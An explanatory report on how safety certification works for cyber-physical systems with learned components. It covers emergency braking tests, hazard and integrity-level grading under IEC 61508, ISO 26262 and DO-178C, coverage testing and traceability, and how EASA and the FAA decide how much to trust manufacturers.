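# Certification of AI-based cyber-physical systems: how trust in manufacturers is established under safety engineering standards

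## Background: what a safety certificate covers

Safety certification determines whether a machine may go on sale or into service. Aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices all go through some form of it. Many of these machines are now cyber-physical systems, meaning that their software senses the physical world and acts on it. An automatic insulin pump, for example, reads a glucose sensor, computes a dose and delivers it. In some of these systems, part of the software is a learned component, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in a camera image. Engineers train such a component on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so data determine what it does. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, attributes the difficulty of certifying learned components to this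 difference.

A safety certificate covers every journey a vehicle makes or every dose a medical device delivers, but the certifier (the authority or independent body that grants it) observes only a few of them. One example is automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road ahead, usually with a camera and sometimes also with radar, and applies the brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, projected in 2024 that its new standard for these systems would save at least 360 lives a year.

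The tests are set out in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. For pedestrians, a tester drives the car in a straight line at a mannequin that stands still, walks along the road, or crosses it at 5 km/h from the right or 8 km/h from the left. In one scenario, a child-sized mannequin comes out from behind two parked dummy cars. The road is dry, smooth and almost level, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain, fog or smoke. Light on the road surface is either at least 2,000 lux (daylight) or at most 0.2 lux (close to darkness). Cars do not reliably pass even these tests. NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 because 2025 model-year cars still struggled at high speed and in low light, according to its press release of 24 November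 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

The light at dusk can fall between the two bands, as does the light at a lit crosswalk at night, for which US highway officials recommend 20 lux. The tests also leave out rain, bends, crowds and wheelchairs. They cannot cover every combination of conditions. If ten such factors matter and each has only five settings, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one run every ten minutes, a test track working day and night would need about 186 years to try each of them once.

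Clothing is one of the missing factors, and it matters a good deal. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' research institute that ran the tests, reports that with 20 lux of street light and plain black clothes, the Honda slowed by 39% and the Mazda by 84%. When the mannequin wore the reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise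 a walking person, neither car slowed at all. The Honda had earlier earned an "advanced" night-time rating from IIHS, whose standard mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers.

Three cars are a small sample, and the testers cut a series short when a car kept failing or kept succeeding, so the percentages are not estimates of performance on the road. Kidd and Spivey also left open whether real work clothing, with its strips on fluorescent fabric, would confuse the systems in the same way. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motorists' association AAA, partly answers this. High-visibility work clothing did no harm by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance in some vehicles to complete loss of detection in others. Overall night-time avoidance in AAA's tests rose from 0% to 60% over six years, but particular combinations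 of car and clothing remained dangerous.

### Hazards, specifications and safety cases

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Emergency braking has at least two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a person, or it may brake hard for no reason and the car behind may hit it. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a certificate does not guarantee that nobody will get hurt.

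Reducing one of the two braking hazards increases the other, because a system that brakes on doubtful evidence will miss fewer pedestrians but make more false stops. Standard No. 127 therefore also includes tests for false stops. The car is driven at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles, and automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking.

The specification is the manufacturer's statement of what the system should do, and the certifier judges the system against it. The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which the system should meet the specification, such as roads, weather and speeds. A narrower domain makes a safety claim easier to defend, but somebody then has to keep the machine inside it. Standard No. 127 also has a narrow domain. Its pedestrian-braking requirement applies only between 10 and 73 km/h and under the listed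 test conditions, so a system that fails in heavy rain can still meet it.

Writing a specification is harder for a learned component than for a conventional program. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, observes that engineers can trace any value in a conventional program to the requirement that justifies it, but generally cannot do so for values in a neural network. This is partly because records are missing and partly because the requirement itself is vague. For example, nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms a computer could check. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is one exception. It has a mathematical specification, and engineers can in principle prove that a trained network satisfies it, though the number of cases makes the proof computationally heavy. For most perception tasks, Terrier sees the operational design domain as a key to making the specification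 more precise.

A safety case combines these pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a car's pedestrian braking is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 60 km/h. Narrower claims support it, for instance that analysts have found the relevant hazards or that the detector recognises adults and children in daylight, and tests and analyses support each of those. This structure lets a reviewer challenge a single step. For example, a reviewer could use Kidd and Spivey's results with reflective strips to challenge the step from "detects a mannequin in standard clothes" to "detects people".

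### Random failures and systematic faults

Bell, a British specialist who chaired the international working group on functional safety, separates machine failures caused by physical faults, such as those from wear, from failures caused by errors people made in specification and design.

Engineers call physical faults of this kind random hardware failures, and they can measure how often these occur. A manufacturer can run thousands of identical relays, count how many fail and calculate a failure rate per hour. If that rate, λ, stays constant, the chance that one relay survives t hours is e^(−λt). Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but the overall rate is predictable with reasonable accuracy, according to a passage from IEC 61508 reproduced in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers. Engineers can therefore calculate how much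 redundancy helps. If each of two independent sensors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing within a year, the chance that both fail within that year is one in a million.

Design mistakes cause a different kind of failure. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) gives the official definition: a failure with a deterministic link to its cause, which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, documentation or a similar factor can eliminate. Replacing the part with a new copy doesn't help, because nothing has worn out. Running a second copy alongside the first doesn't help either, because both contain the same mistake and fail on the same input. Every other copy the company has sold also contains the mistake.

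Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. The failure to respond to reflective strips looks like a systematic fault, because nothing had visibly broken in the Honda or the Mazda, and other cars with the same cameras and software would presumably behave the same way. Kidd and Spivey could not say what caused the failure.

One could still define a failure rate as how often an input that triggers a fatal failure occurs. This rate is hard to estimate because it depends on how people use the machine and on which undiscovered mistakes remain in it. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, on the grounds that no known method produced results that deserved confidence.

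Nobody can measure the mistakes left in a program, but a regulator can at least control how mistakes get in and how hard people look for them. Standards for safety-related software therefore prescribe how to write requirements, how to review a design, and how much of the code the tests must exercise. These demands are graded by integrity level, with stricter demands where a failure would be more dangerous. The company keeps records from each stage of the safety lifecycle, from hazard analysis to the system's retirement.

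Aviation engineers call this development assurance. Delseny and colleagues describe its aim as confidence that a team worked with enough discipline to limit the likelihood of development errors. This aim is modest and easily overstated. A team that meets the strictest grade has good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it has not measured how many remain.

### Process evidence and product evidence

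Process evidence is the record of a manufacturer's discipline during development. It includes plans, reviews, audits, and the links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Product evidence concerns the finished machine and consists of tests, mathematical proofs, and operating records. Standard No. 127 relies almost entirely on product evidence. A car passes if it gives its warning and stops before reaching the mannequin, regardless of its maker's development records.

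A track test gives direct evidence only of how a system behaves on the track. Kidd and Spivey add that fixed mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for the mannequin. A design review can catch a mistake that no tester would have thought to provoke, but the reviewer is looking at documents, and a team that carries out every prescribed step correctly can still build the wrong thing if its initial requirements were wrong.

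Regulators have not settled on a balance between assessing the development process and assessing the product. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration began work on Overarching Properties, a short list of properties that would suffice for certification if an applicant could show that the product has them. Delseny and colleagues list three: the intended functions must be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour; the implementation must carry out those functions correctly under foreseeable conditions; and anything in the implementation beyond those functions must have no unacceptable effect on safety. This approach shifts attention from the process to the product, though they consider the properties too abstract to apply without further refinement.

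The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to run audited safety management systems over the whole life of the driving system (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. In-service monitoring provides evidence about the product, so the UN approach still covers the vehicle itself. But it no longer treats a fixed set of track tests as enough to establish that a car can safely drive itself everywhere it is designed to operate.

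### Who decides

Who assesses the evidence depends on the industry and the country. Aircraft need an authority's approval before they enter service, and the authority recognises certain industry standards as acceptable ways of showing compliance. European railways also use an independent assessor, who examines the system and its safety case and writes a report before the company can apply for approval. The authority then relies on the assessor's opinion. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. They declare that a model meets the federal standards and sell it without prior approval, but the regulator can later buy cars, test them and order a recall. In Europe, an authority approves each new type of vehicle. Compliance with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, is mostly voluntary.

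Under all of these arrangements, the manufacturer produces most of the evidence. An aviation authority reads plans, analyses and test reports that the applicant wrote, and a rail assessor starts from the applicant's own safety case. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta (2021), who propose that certifiers also check systems in use, describe current certification as establishing trust in manufacturers. The company demonstrates excellence in following safety standards throughout the engineering process, and the certifier trusts the machine because it trusts the company.

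Proof of good engineering practice justifies trust in a product only if the records are honest and the prescribed practices cover the stages of development where mistakes can be introduced. In ordinary software, those stages are requirements, design and coding, and the standards address all of them. A learned component gets much of its behaviour from the choice and labelling of training data and from the training itself, activities that the development standards examined by Delseny and colleagues do not consider. A company could therefore satisfy every clause about its code and still leave the certifier knowing very little about a learned component, such as one that recognises pedestrians.

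## The evidence that safety standards require from design to operation

Safety standards require records that cover a system from the first list of hazards to the last repair. An emergency-braking function with hand-written rules shows how these records fit together. A radar and a camera detect obstacles, and a short program compares their readings and controls the brakes. Suppose the developers worry that the car might brake hard with nothing in front of it.

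Engineers usually draw the stages of development as a V. Down the left side, they turn safety goals into requirements, requirements into a design, and the design into small units of code. Up the right side, they test in the opposite order, starting with single units, then the assembled software and hardware, then the finished car. Each test checks the document at the same height on the left, so unit tests check the design of each unit, integration tests check the architecture, and validation in the car checks the safety goals. Teams repeat stages in practice. Fowler (2022) points out in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that even setting the scope of the hazard analysis may take several rounds.

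### The standards and their current editions

IEC 61508 divides a system's life into 16 phases: five for analysis, eight for planning and building, and three for operation, modification and disposal. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets the airworthiness rules.

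DO-178C, completed in 2011, and the second edition of ISO 26262, from December 2018, are both still current. According to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles*, a third edition is at the working-draft stage, and comments on its vocabulary closed in March 2026. The testing company UL wrote in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would not appear before 2027, and even 2027 now looks early.

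IEC 61508 is closer to a new edition. Voting on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still lists the second edition, from 2010, as the published one. *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association, an industry group that helps companies apply the standard, gives early 2027 as the likely date for the new edition.

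### Hazard analysis and safety goals

Under ISO 26262, analysts define hazardous events by combining each malfunction with a driving situation. Unintended hard braking in motorway traffic is one hazardous event, and the same braking on an empty country road is another. For each event, they grade the severity of the possible injury (S), how often the situation arises (E, for exposure), and how well a driver could prevent harm (C, for controllability).

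| Grade | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe to life-threatening, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable: most drivers could prevent injury |
| 3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
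| 4 | – | High probability: most operating conditions | – |

Together the grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). If no grade is 0, the level depends on their sum: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For example, S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. For sums below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

For unintended braking in motorway traffic, the team might choose S3, because a rear-end collision at speed can kill the car's occupants. It might choose E4, because drivers often have another vehicle behind them, and C2, because most drivers could cancel the braking with the accelerator or, if they were the ones following, would have left enough room to stop. The sum is 9, so the event gets ASIL C.

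These ratings are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones. If it thought few drivers would react in time, it would choose C3 and arrive at ASIL D. The definitions of the ratings leave room for such differences, and the engineering society SAE has published guidance, J2980, to narrow them. An assessor who reads the hazard analysis therefore needs the reasons for each rating. The team makes these judgements before it writes any code, and the rigour required in all later work depends on them.

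The team then writes a safety goal, which inherits the event's level. In this example, the goal might be that the function must not brake hard unless an obstacle is in the car's path (ASIL C). A good goal leaves the solution open. Fowler's example is a busy road that pedestrians need to cross. The requirement is to keep people and moving traffic apart in time or space, which a signalled crossing, a footbridge or an underpass could all do.

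Fowler also separates two ways in which a safety function can fall short. It may fail to act, which leaves people with a danger that existed anyway, or it may act wrongly and create a new one. Unintended braking belongs to the second kind. He writes the balance as

actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − risk from wrong operation − risk from failure to act

where the maximum is what the function would achieve if it never failed. A study of failures covers only the last two terms, so it can't show on its own that the remaining risk is tolerable. Somebody also has to establish how much the function helps when it works. Fowler's earlier review of standards in rail and air traffic management found that some concentrated on the reliability of safety systems and neglected how much risk those systems could remove.

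ISO 26262 is similarly limited to hazards caused by malfunctions. It excludes nominal performance, and ISO's draft of the next edition keeps that exclusion. For example, the standard covers a programming mistake that makes a car brake, but it largely excludes a case where the radar and camera work as designed, the program follows its requirements, and the car still brakes for a steel plate in the road.

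### How each standard sets the level of rigour

IEC 61508 starts from how much risk a safety function must remove. Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat once in ten years without protection, and one such accident in 5,000 years is tolerable. The shutdown system may then fail at most one time in 500 when the plant needs it (0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002). Fowler reproduces the bands that convert such a figure into a safety integrity level (SIL). The middle column below is for functions needed no more than once a year, and the right-hand column is for those needed more often or continuously.

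| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's shutdown system falls under SIL 2. For a function that runs continuously, the upper limit of SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years. No company may claim a failure rate below the SIL 4 band for a single system. A company also can't avoid the standard by claiming that its ordinary control system rarely fails. If it claims fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a control function, the control system itself must meet the standard.

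Aviation engineers determine the software level by how a failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. DO-178C sets objectives for each level. Some objectives require independence, meaning that an item must be checked by someone other than whoever wrote it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
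| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among passengers, or a crew much less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margin or heavier workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of its objectives need an independent checker, so the extra rigour at the top of the scale consists largely of independent checking.

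The three scales cannot be converted into one another. An ASIL takes account of how well drivers can cope with a hazard, while an aviation level depends mainly on how bad the outcome could be, and a SIL is a band of target failure rates. On all three scales, though, the level determines which methods developers apply and which records the assessor expects.

### Requirements, design and code

A 74-page template for IEC 61508 software, published by The 61508 Association (2023), shows unusually clearly what an assessor looks for in those records. It lists 45 numbered subjects to check. The first is the development plan, which must have a revision number, show that people reviewed and approved it, and name who does what. Much of the template consists of similar checks. They matter because a review that nobody can tie to a particular version of a document is weak evidence about the version of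 the software that went on sale.

The next record is the safety requirements specification. For the braking function, one entry might read as follows, with invented numbers:

*Requirement 17. The software shall command braking above 0.3 g only if the radar and the camera both report an object in the car's path and the estimated time to collision is below 1.5 seconds.*

The assessor checks a sample of such entries to see whether the wording is precise enough to test and whether each requirement follows from one at the system level. The template also includes questions about values that are invalid, out of range or late, so someone must decide what the program should do when the camera's message does not arrive. Under the template, repeated rewriting is a warning sign. If the developers have rewritten Requirement 17 many times, the assessor should find out why they could not settle it.

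The required rigour rises with the safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 3 the assessor expects a notation with an exact meaning, and proof that the requirements cover the whole system specification. At SIL 4 the developers must use a formal method, which means stating the function in mathematics so that they can analyse it systematically.

The team writes the validation plan before it designs the software. According to The 61508 Association, the plan has to state the input signals, the expected outputs and the criteria for passing, and the assessor should agree to its scope. This makes it harder for the team to justify accepting whatever the program does when they later run it.

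In the design stage, engineers divide the work among parts and record the result in an architecture document. They may split a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts and develop each to a lower level, so an ASIL C requirement can become one at B and one at A. The assessor then wants proof that the parts are independent, since a shared library could introduce the same mistake into both. When unrelated functions share a computer, the team must develop all of them to the highest level that any one of them needs, unless it can show that they do not interfere with each other.

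Analysts also examine how the software components might fail and what would follow. The new software part of the IEC standard (2026) moves this analysis from the final safety assessment to the architectural design stage, when design changes are still fairly inexpensive.

The decision in Requirement 17 comes down to a single line of code:

`brake = radar AND camera AND close`

Here `close` means that the time to collision is below the limit. At this stage the assessor reads the code, the notes from code reviews and the reports from static analysis, in which a tool looks for errors without running the program. The standards also restrict how programmers write code. *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, a white paper from the test-tool maker Parasoft, includes the IEC 61508 tables of these restrictions. They cover limits on interrupts, pointers and recursion, which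 make a program's behaviour harder to predict.

Most entries in these tables are "recommended" or "highly recommended", and neither term makes a method compulsory. According to *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a help page from the automation supplier Omron, the hardware part of IEC 61508 requires a company that leaves out a highly recommended technique to explain why. An assessor therefore judges the company's choices and reasons, and two assessors may disagree about a reason.

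Safety standards also require evidence about software development tools. IEC's 2010 definitions classify these tools by the damage a fault in the tool could do. A faulty text editor can't put a mistake into the program by itself. A faulty test tool can miss an existing mistake, and a faulty compiler can add one to correct code.

### Unit tests and MC/DC

A unit test runs one small piece of code with chosen inputs and compares the output with what the design specifies. The assessor reads the test specification, the results and a coverage report, which shows how much of the code the tests exercised. Coverage can mean several things, and the differences matter for the braking line.

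Suppose the programmer typed OR in place of the first AND, so that the line became

`brake = (radar OR camera) AND close`

The car would now brake hard whenever either sensor reported a nearby object, including one that wasn't there.

| Radar reports object | Camera reports object | Close | Requirement 17 | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | brake | brakes |
| no | yes | yes | do not brake | brakes |
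| yes | no | yes | do not brake | brakes |
| yes | yes | no | do not brake | does not brake |
| no | no | no | do not brake | does not brake |

Branch coverage only requires the tests to make each decision evaluate to both true and false. The tests in the first and last rows do that, and the faulty program passes both, so the test report would show 100% branch coverage and no failed tests.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests in which each condition changes the decision while the others stay fixed. The first four rows are enough for the correct line, because each of the second, third and fourth rows changes one condition from the first row, and the decision changes with it. For the faulty line, full MC/DC requires a run in which only the radar reports a nearby object, because a report from the camera would hide the radar's effect. Requirement 17 forbids braking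 in that run, so the tester finds the mistake when the program brakes.

MC/DC also requires few tests. A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, but n + 1 tests are often enough. For ten conditions, that means 11 tests out of 1,024 combinations. MC/DC cannot detect a missing condition, however. If the programmer had forgotten `close`, the tests could still fully cover the two remaining conditions. MC/DC also reveals little about a neural network, because its code contains hardly any decisions of this kind.

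DO-178C requires MC/DC at Level A. In the IEC 61508 tables that Parasoft reproduces, full MC/DC is recommended at SIL 1 to 3 and highly recommended only at SIL 4, while full branch coverage is highly recommended from SIL 3. ISO 26262 likewise reserves its stronger recommendation of MC/DC for its top level, ASIL D. The braking function is rated ASIL C, so its team could argue for branch coverage alone. The team would then depend on testers to work from the wording of Requirement 17, notice the word "both", and try one sensor at a time. Good testers would do this, but the coverage report wouldn't show whether they had.

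### Traceability

Traceability is the set of recorded links between requirements, design, code and tests. For Requirement 17, the links lead up to the safety goal about unintended braking and down to the design of the decision unit, its line of code, the tests and their results.

A reviewer can trace requirements forward to code and tests to find any that nobody implemented or tested, and trace code back to requirements to find code that no requirement calls for. For example, an engineer might leave in a factory routine that applies full brake pressure to check the pump, which could do considerable harm in a braking system. Every requirement might still have its code and every test might pass, so the reviewer would discover the problem only by looking for the routine's requirement and finding none. DO-178C requires links in both directions, and in Parasoft's tables most of the corresponding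 entries rise from recommended to highly recommended at SIL 3.

An auditor can use the links to judge the whole file from a small sample. She picks Requirement 17 and asks for the review that approved it, the code that implements it and the test results. Then she compares version numbers. If the results are for version 3.1 of the program but the car runs version 3.2, the company has to show what changed and why the old results still hold. She might next pick a line of code at random and ask which requirement it implements. If she finds a broken link, the braking function may still be safe, but she has reason to check a larger sample.

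This only works if the company controls its files. The 61508 Association expects the company to prevent unauthorised changes, document each approved one, and be able to rebuild earlier versions exactly. These files include the development tools as well as the program, because a newer compiler could produce a different program from the same source code.

### Integration, validation and release

Some mistakes appear only during integration, when the team combines the units on the real computer and connects the real sensors. Suppose the camera stops sending messages and the program keeps using its last report, which was "object ahead". The radar then produces one false echo, the two sensors seem to agree, and the car brakes on an empty road. Every unit may have passed its own tests, because the fault lies in the timing between them. The assessor reads the integration test report, which should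 identify the exact hardware and software that the team tested.

In validation, the team tests the finished car against the safety goal. They might drive it over a steel plate and between parked cars, as the false-stop tests in the US braking standard require, and add runs with the camera disconnected or the radar signal disturbed. The validation report compares the results with the criteria in the plan and explains any differences.

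For release, the company freezes one version, lists its known problems and sets out the argument that the system is safe enough. IEC's draft of the third edition (2025) mentions a safety case as one way of showing that a product meets all the relevant requirements. An assessor examines the argument and the records that support it. The new edition will also set minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess.

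Aviation authorities review a project at set stages, starting with the plans, so they can object to a poor test strategy before the applicant has spent a year on it. They also audit the organisation itself, in addition to reviewing individual products.

### Operation and change

Drivers and mechanics can undo much of this work after the sale. If a workshop replaces a windscreen and refits the camera at a slightly wrong angle, the program will receive input its designers never planned for. The evidence for this stage therefore includes service instructions, repair records and incident reports.

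Suppose several drivers report hard braking under the same motorway bridge, and engineers decide to lower the limit in Requirement 17 from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds. The change needs a written request and an impact analysis listing everything it could affect. A lower limit should reduce false stops, but it also delays braking for real obstacles, so the team has to reopen the hazard analysis to consider the risk of braking too late. The team then changes the requirement, the code and the tests, and issues a new version.

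How much the team must retest after a change depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). In the IEC 61508 tables, rechecking the changed module is highly recommended at every SIL, but rechecking other affected modules only from SIL 2 up. IEC's new software part adds requirements on regression testing, in which a team repeats earlier tests to check whether a change has broken anything. The company also keeps master copies of the released software and its documents for as long as the software is in use, so that an investigator can later examine what was running in a car.

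### From rigour to a claim about faults

The braking example somewhat supports the inference that more rigour probably leaves fewer faults. MC/DC exposes the mistaken OR, backward tracing exposes the leftover pump routine, and an integration test exposes the stale camera report. A team that skipped these steps could have sold a car with all three faults.

The introduction to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 states that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification and design. It still permits a manufacturer to claim that the target failure rate "can be considered to be achieved" once the product meets all the requirements, and the 2025 draft keeps this wording. For software, analysts derive a target rate from the risk, the rate determines the safety integrity level (SIL), and the SIL determines the development methods.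 Developers who have applied those methods may claim the rate, although nobody has measured it.

So a SIL 3 label on a braking program would mean that the developers had used the methods set for SIL 3, not that somebody had observed fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. IEC bases those methods on industry experience and judgement, which deserve some weight. But they don't establish that moving up one level makes software failures ten times rarer, as one might infer from the bands.

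In a mailing-list post, *What do we know about software reliability?*, Ladkin (2020) says the standard deliberately omits probabilities for systematic failure, and calls the subject controversial. The standard instead grades a component's "systematic capability", meaning its suitability for use in a function with a given SIL, and attaches no failure rate to the grade. A supplier can sell a controller with systematic capability 3 but not, strictly speaking, a "SIL 3 controller", because a SIL belongs to a safety function, not a component. People confuse the two often enough that the IEC lists a clearer distinction between them among the main changes in the third edition.

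The inference is weakest where the requirement itself is wrong. Suppose radar and camera both register the shadow and steelwork of a bridge as a stopped lorry. Requirement 17 then calls for braking, the code implements it correctly, every test passes with full MC/DC, and every link in the file is intact. More rigorous coding and testing would only make the program implement the bad requirement more reliably. Only operating records can show whether higher levels lead to fewer failures in service.

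## How authorities judge the manufacturer as well as the product

An authority rarely has the staff to read every record in a manufacturer's safety file, so it chooses which to check and accepts the rest unread. The company's past conduct often influences that choice. In some industries, the authority formally approves the company as well as its products.

### Approved design organisations in Europe

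The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and approves the companies that produce them. The rules and official guidance appear in EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*. To get a design organisation approval, a company needs a management system that covers safety and design. For safety, it must look for hazards, manage the risks and report incidents. For design, someone independent must verify each demonstration that a design meets the rules before the company declares that it does. Other staff monitor whether the company follows the rules and whether its system is adequate. The verifiers and monitors all work for the company or on its behalf.

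EASA investigates a company before approving it. Its *21.B.430 Initial certification procedure* requires the investigators to meet the head of the design organisation at least once, to make sure that this person understands the role. It also requires the company to correct every problem the investigators find.

An approved company may decide whether a change to an aircraft is minor or major, and it may approve minor changes itself. Since 2019 it may also be allowed to certify some major changes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) limits this power to changes of little novelty, and to companies that have already handled similar changes well with EASA involved. For example, a company that has fitted the same kind of antenna to several aircraft under EASA's supervision might certify the next installation alone, provided that the design, the operation and the whole certification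 process are essentially the same as before.

EASA's guidance also lists changes that a company may not certify in this way, including changes to critical parts whose failure alone could be catastrophic and changes modelled on an earlier one since found to breach the rules. The company therefore earns trust for one type of work at a time.

The approval has no expiry date and lasts as long as the company follows the rules, admits investigators and can show that its system controls its designs. When investigators find a breach, the company must identify the root cause and correct it within an agreed period. The British version of the rule, UK CAA's *21.B.433 Findings and corrective actions; observations*, lets the authority limit, suspend or revoke the approval if the company fails to correct a breach of the most serious grade.

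### How EASA decides what to check

EASA decides how closely to examine each part of a project by estimating how likely the company is to have missed a breach of the rules and how much harm the breach could do. The British text, UK CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, lists four factors: how novel the project is, how complex, how critical for safety, and how well the company has performed in that field before.

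EASA's *Certification Memorandum* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, uses these factors to assign a risk class from 1 (least checking) to 4 (most). The last three columns below show the class for companies with different records.

| Effect of a missed breach | Novel or complex? | High performance | Medium performance | Low or unknown performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not critical | Neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
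| Not critical | One of the two | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Not critical | Both | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Critical | Neither | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Critical | One of the two | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Critical | Both | 3 | 4 | 4 |

For software, EASA carries out no audits and reviews no documents in class 1. In class 2, its experts audit the plans and the final results from their desks. Class 3 adds one visit to the company or its subcontractor, and class 4 typically involves two visits.

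A company's record can greatly affect how closely EASA checks even level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft. If the software had one novel feature, a highly rated company would get only desk audits, while a newcomer would get two visits. If it were neither novel nor complex, EASA could accept it from the highly rated company without looking at any of it. EASA keeps the right to review any data, and it reconsiders the class if the company reports difficulties or if other information undermines the original assumptions.

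The classes work similarly for flight tests of an aircraft's handling, where the rules partly depend on a pilot's judgement. EASA's crew flies none of the test points in class 1, a small agreed number in class 2 and a large number in class 4.

This system assumes that past performance predicts the quality of future work, which is more plausible for a company's fifth antenna than for its first neural network. EASA's guidance partly allows for this, because new development techniques count as novel. A first learned component in a critical function would probably be both novel and complex, which would put it in class 3 even for a company with the best rating. That seems right, since experience with hand-written code is weak evidence that a team can choose and label training data well. EASA can also record a company's performance separately for software or for a single aircraft system, so a good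 record in cabin design need not reduce the checks on flight software.

### Delegation to company employees in the United States

In the United States, some of the manufacturer's own employees act for the authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a company an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit inside the company carry out certain inspections and engineering approvals on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, the unit's members are company employees who approve items for the FAA, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. FAA staff supervise such units, and a central office described in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* works to keep that supervision consistent.

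A unit member who refuses to sign may delay her employer's product, so the arrangement depends on her being able to refuse without being punished. In January 2023, the FAA appointed an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, as Congress had required. The panel included people from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers with delegated powers. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Interviewees, including unit members, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect people from retaliation for raising concerns. The panel also credited Boeing with reorganising the management of unit members, which reduced opportunities for interference.

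An auditor would struggle to learn these things from a safety file. But the inquiry took about a year and covered a single company, so an authority could hardly repeat it for every applicant.

According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA can withdraw a company's whole authorisation or a single power. In 2019 it took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft but left the authorisation itself in place. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reports that the FAA extended the authorisation for three years from 1 June 2025, so the current term runs into 2028.

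### Automated driving and ordinary cars

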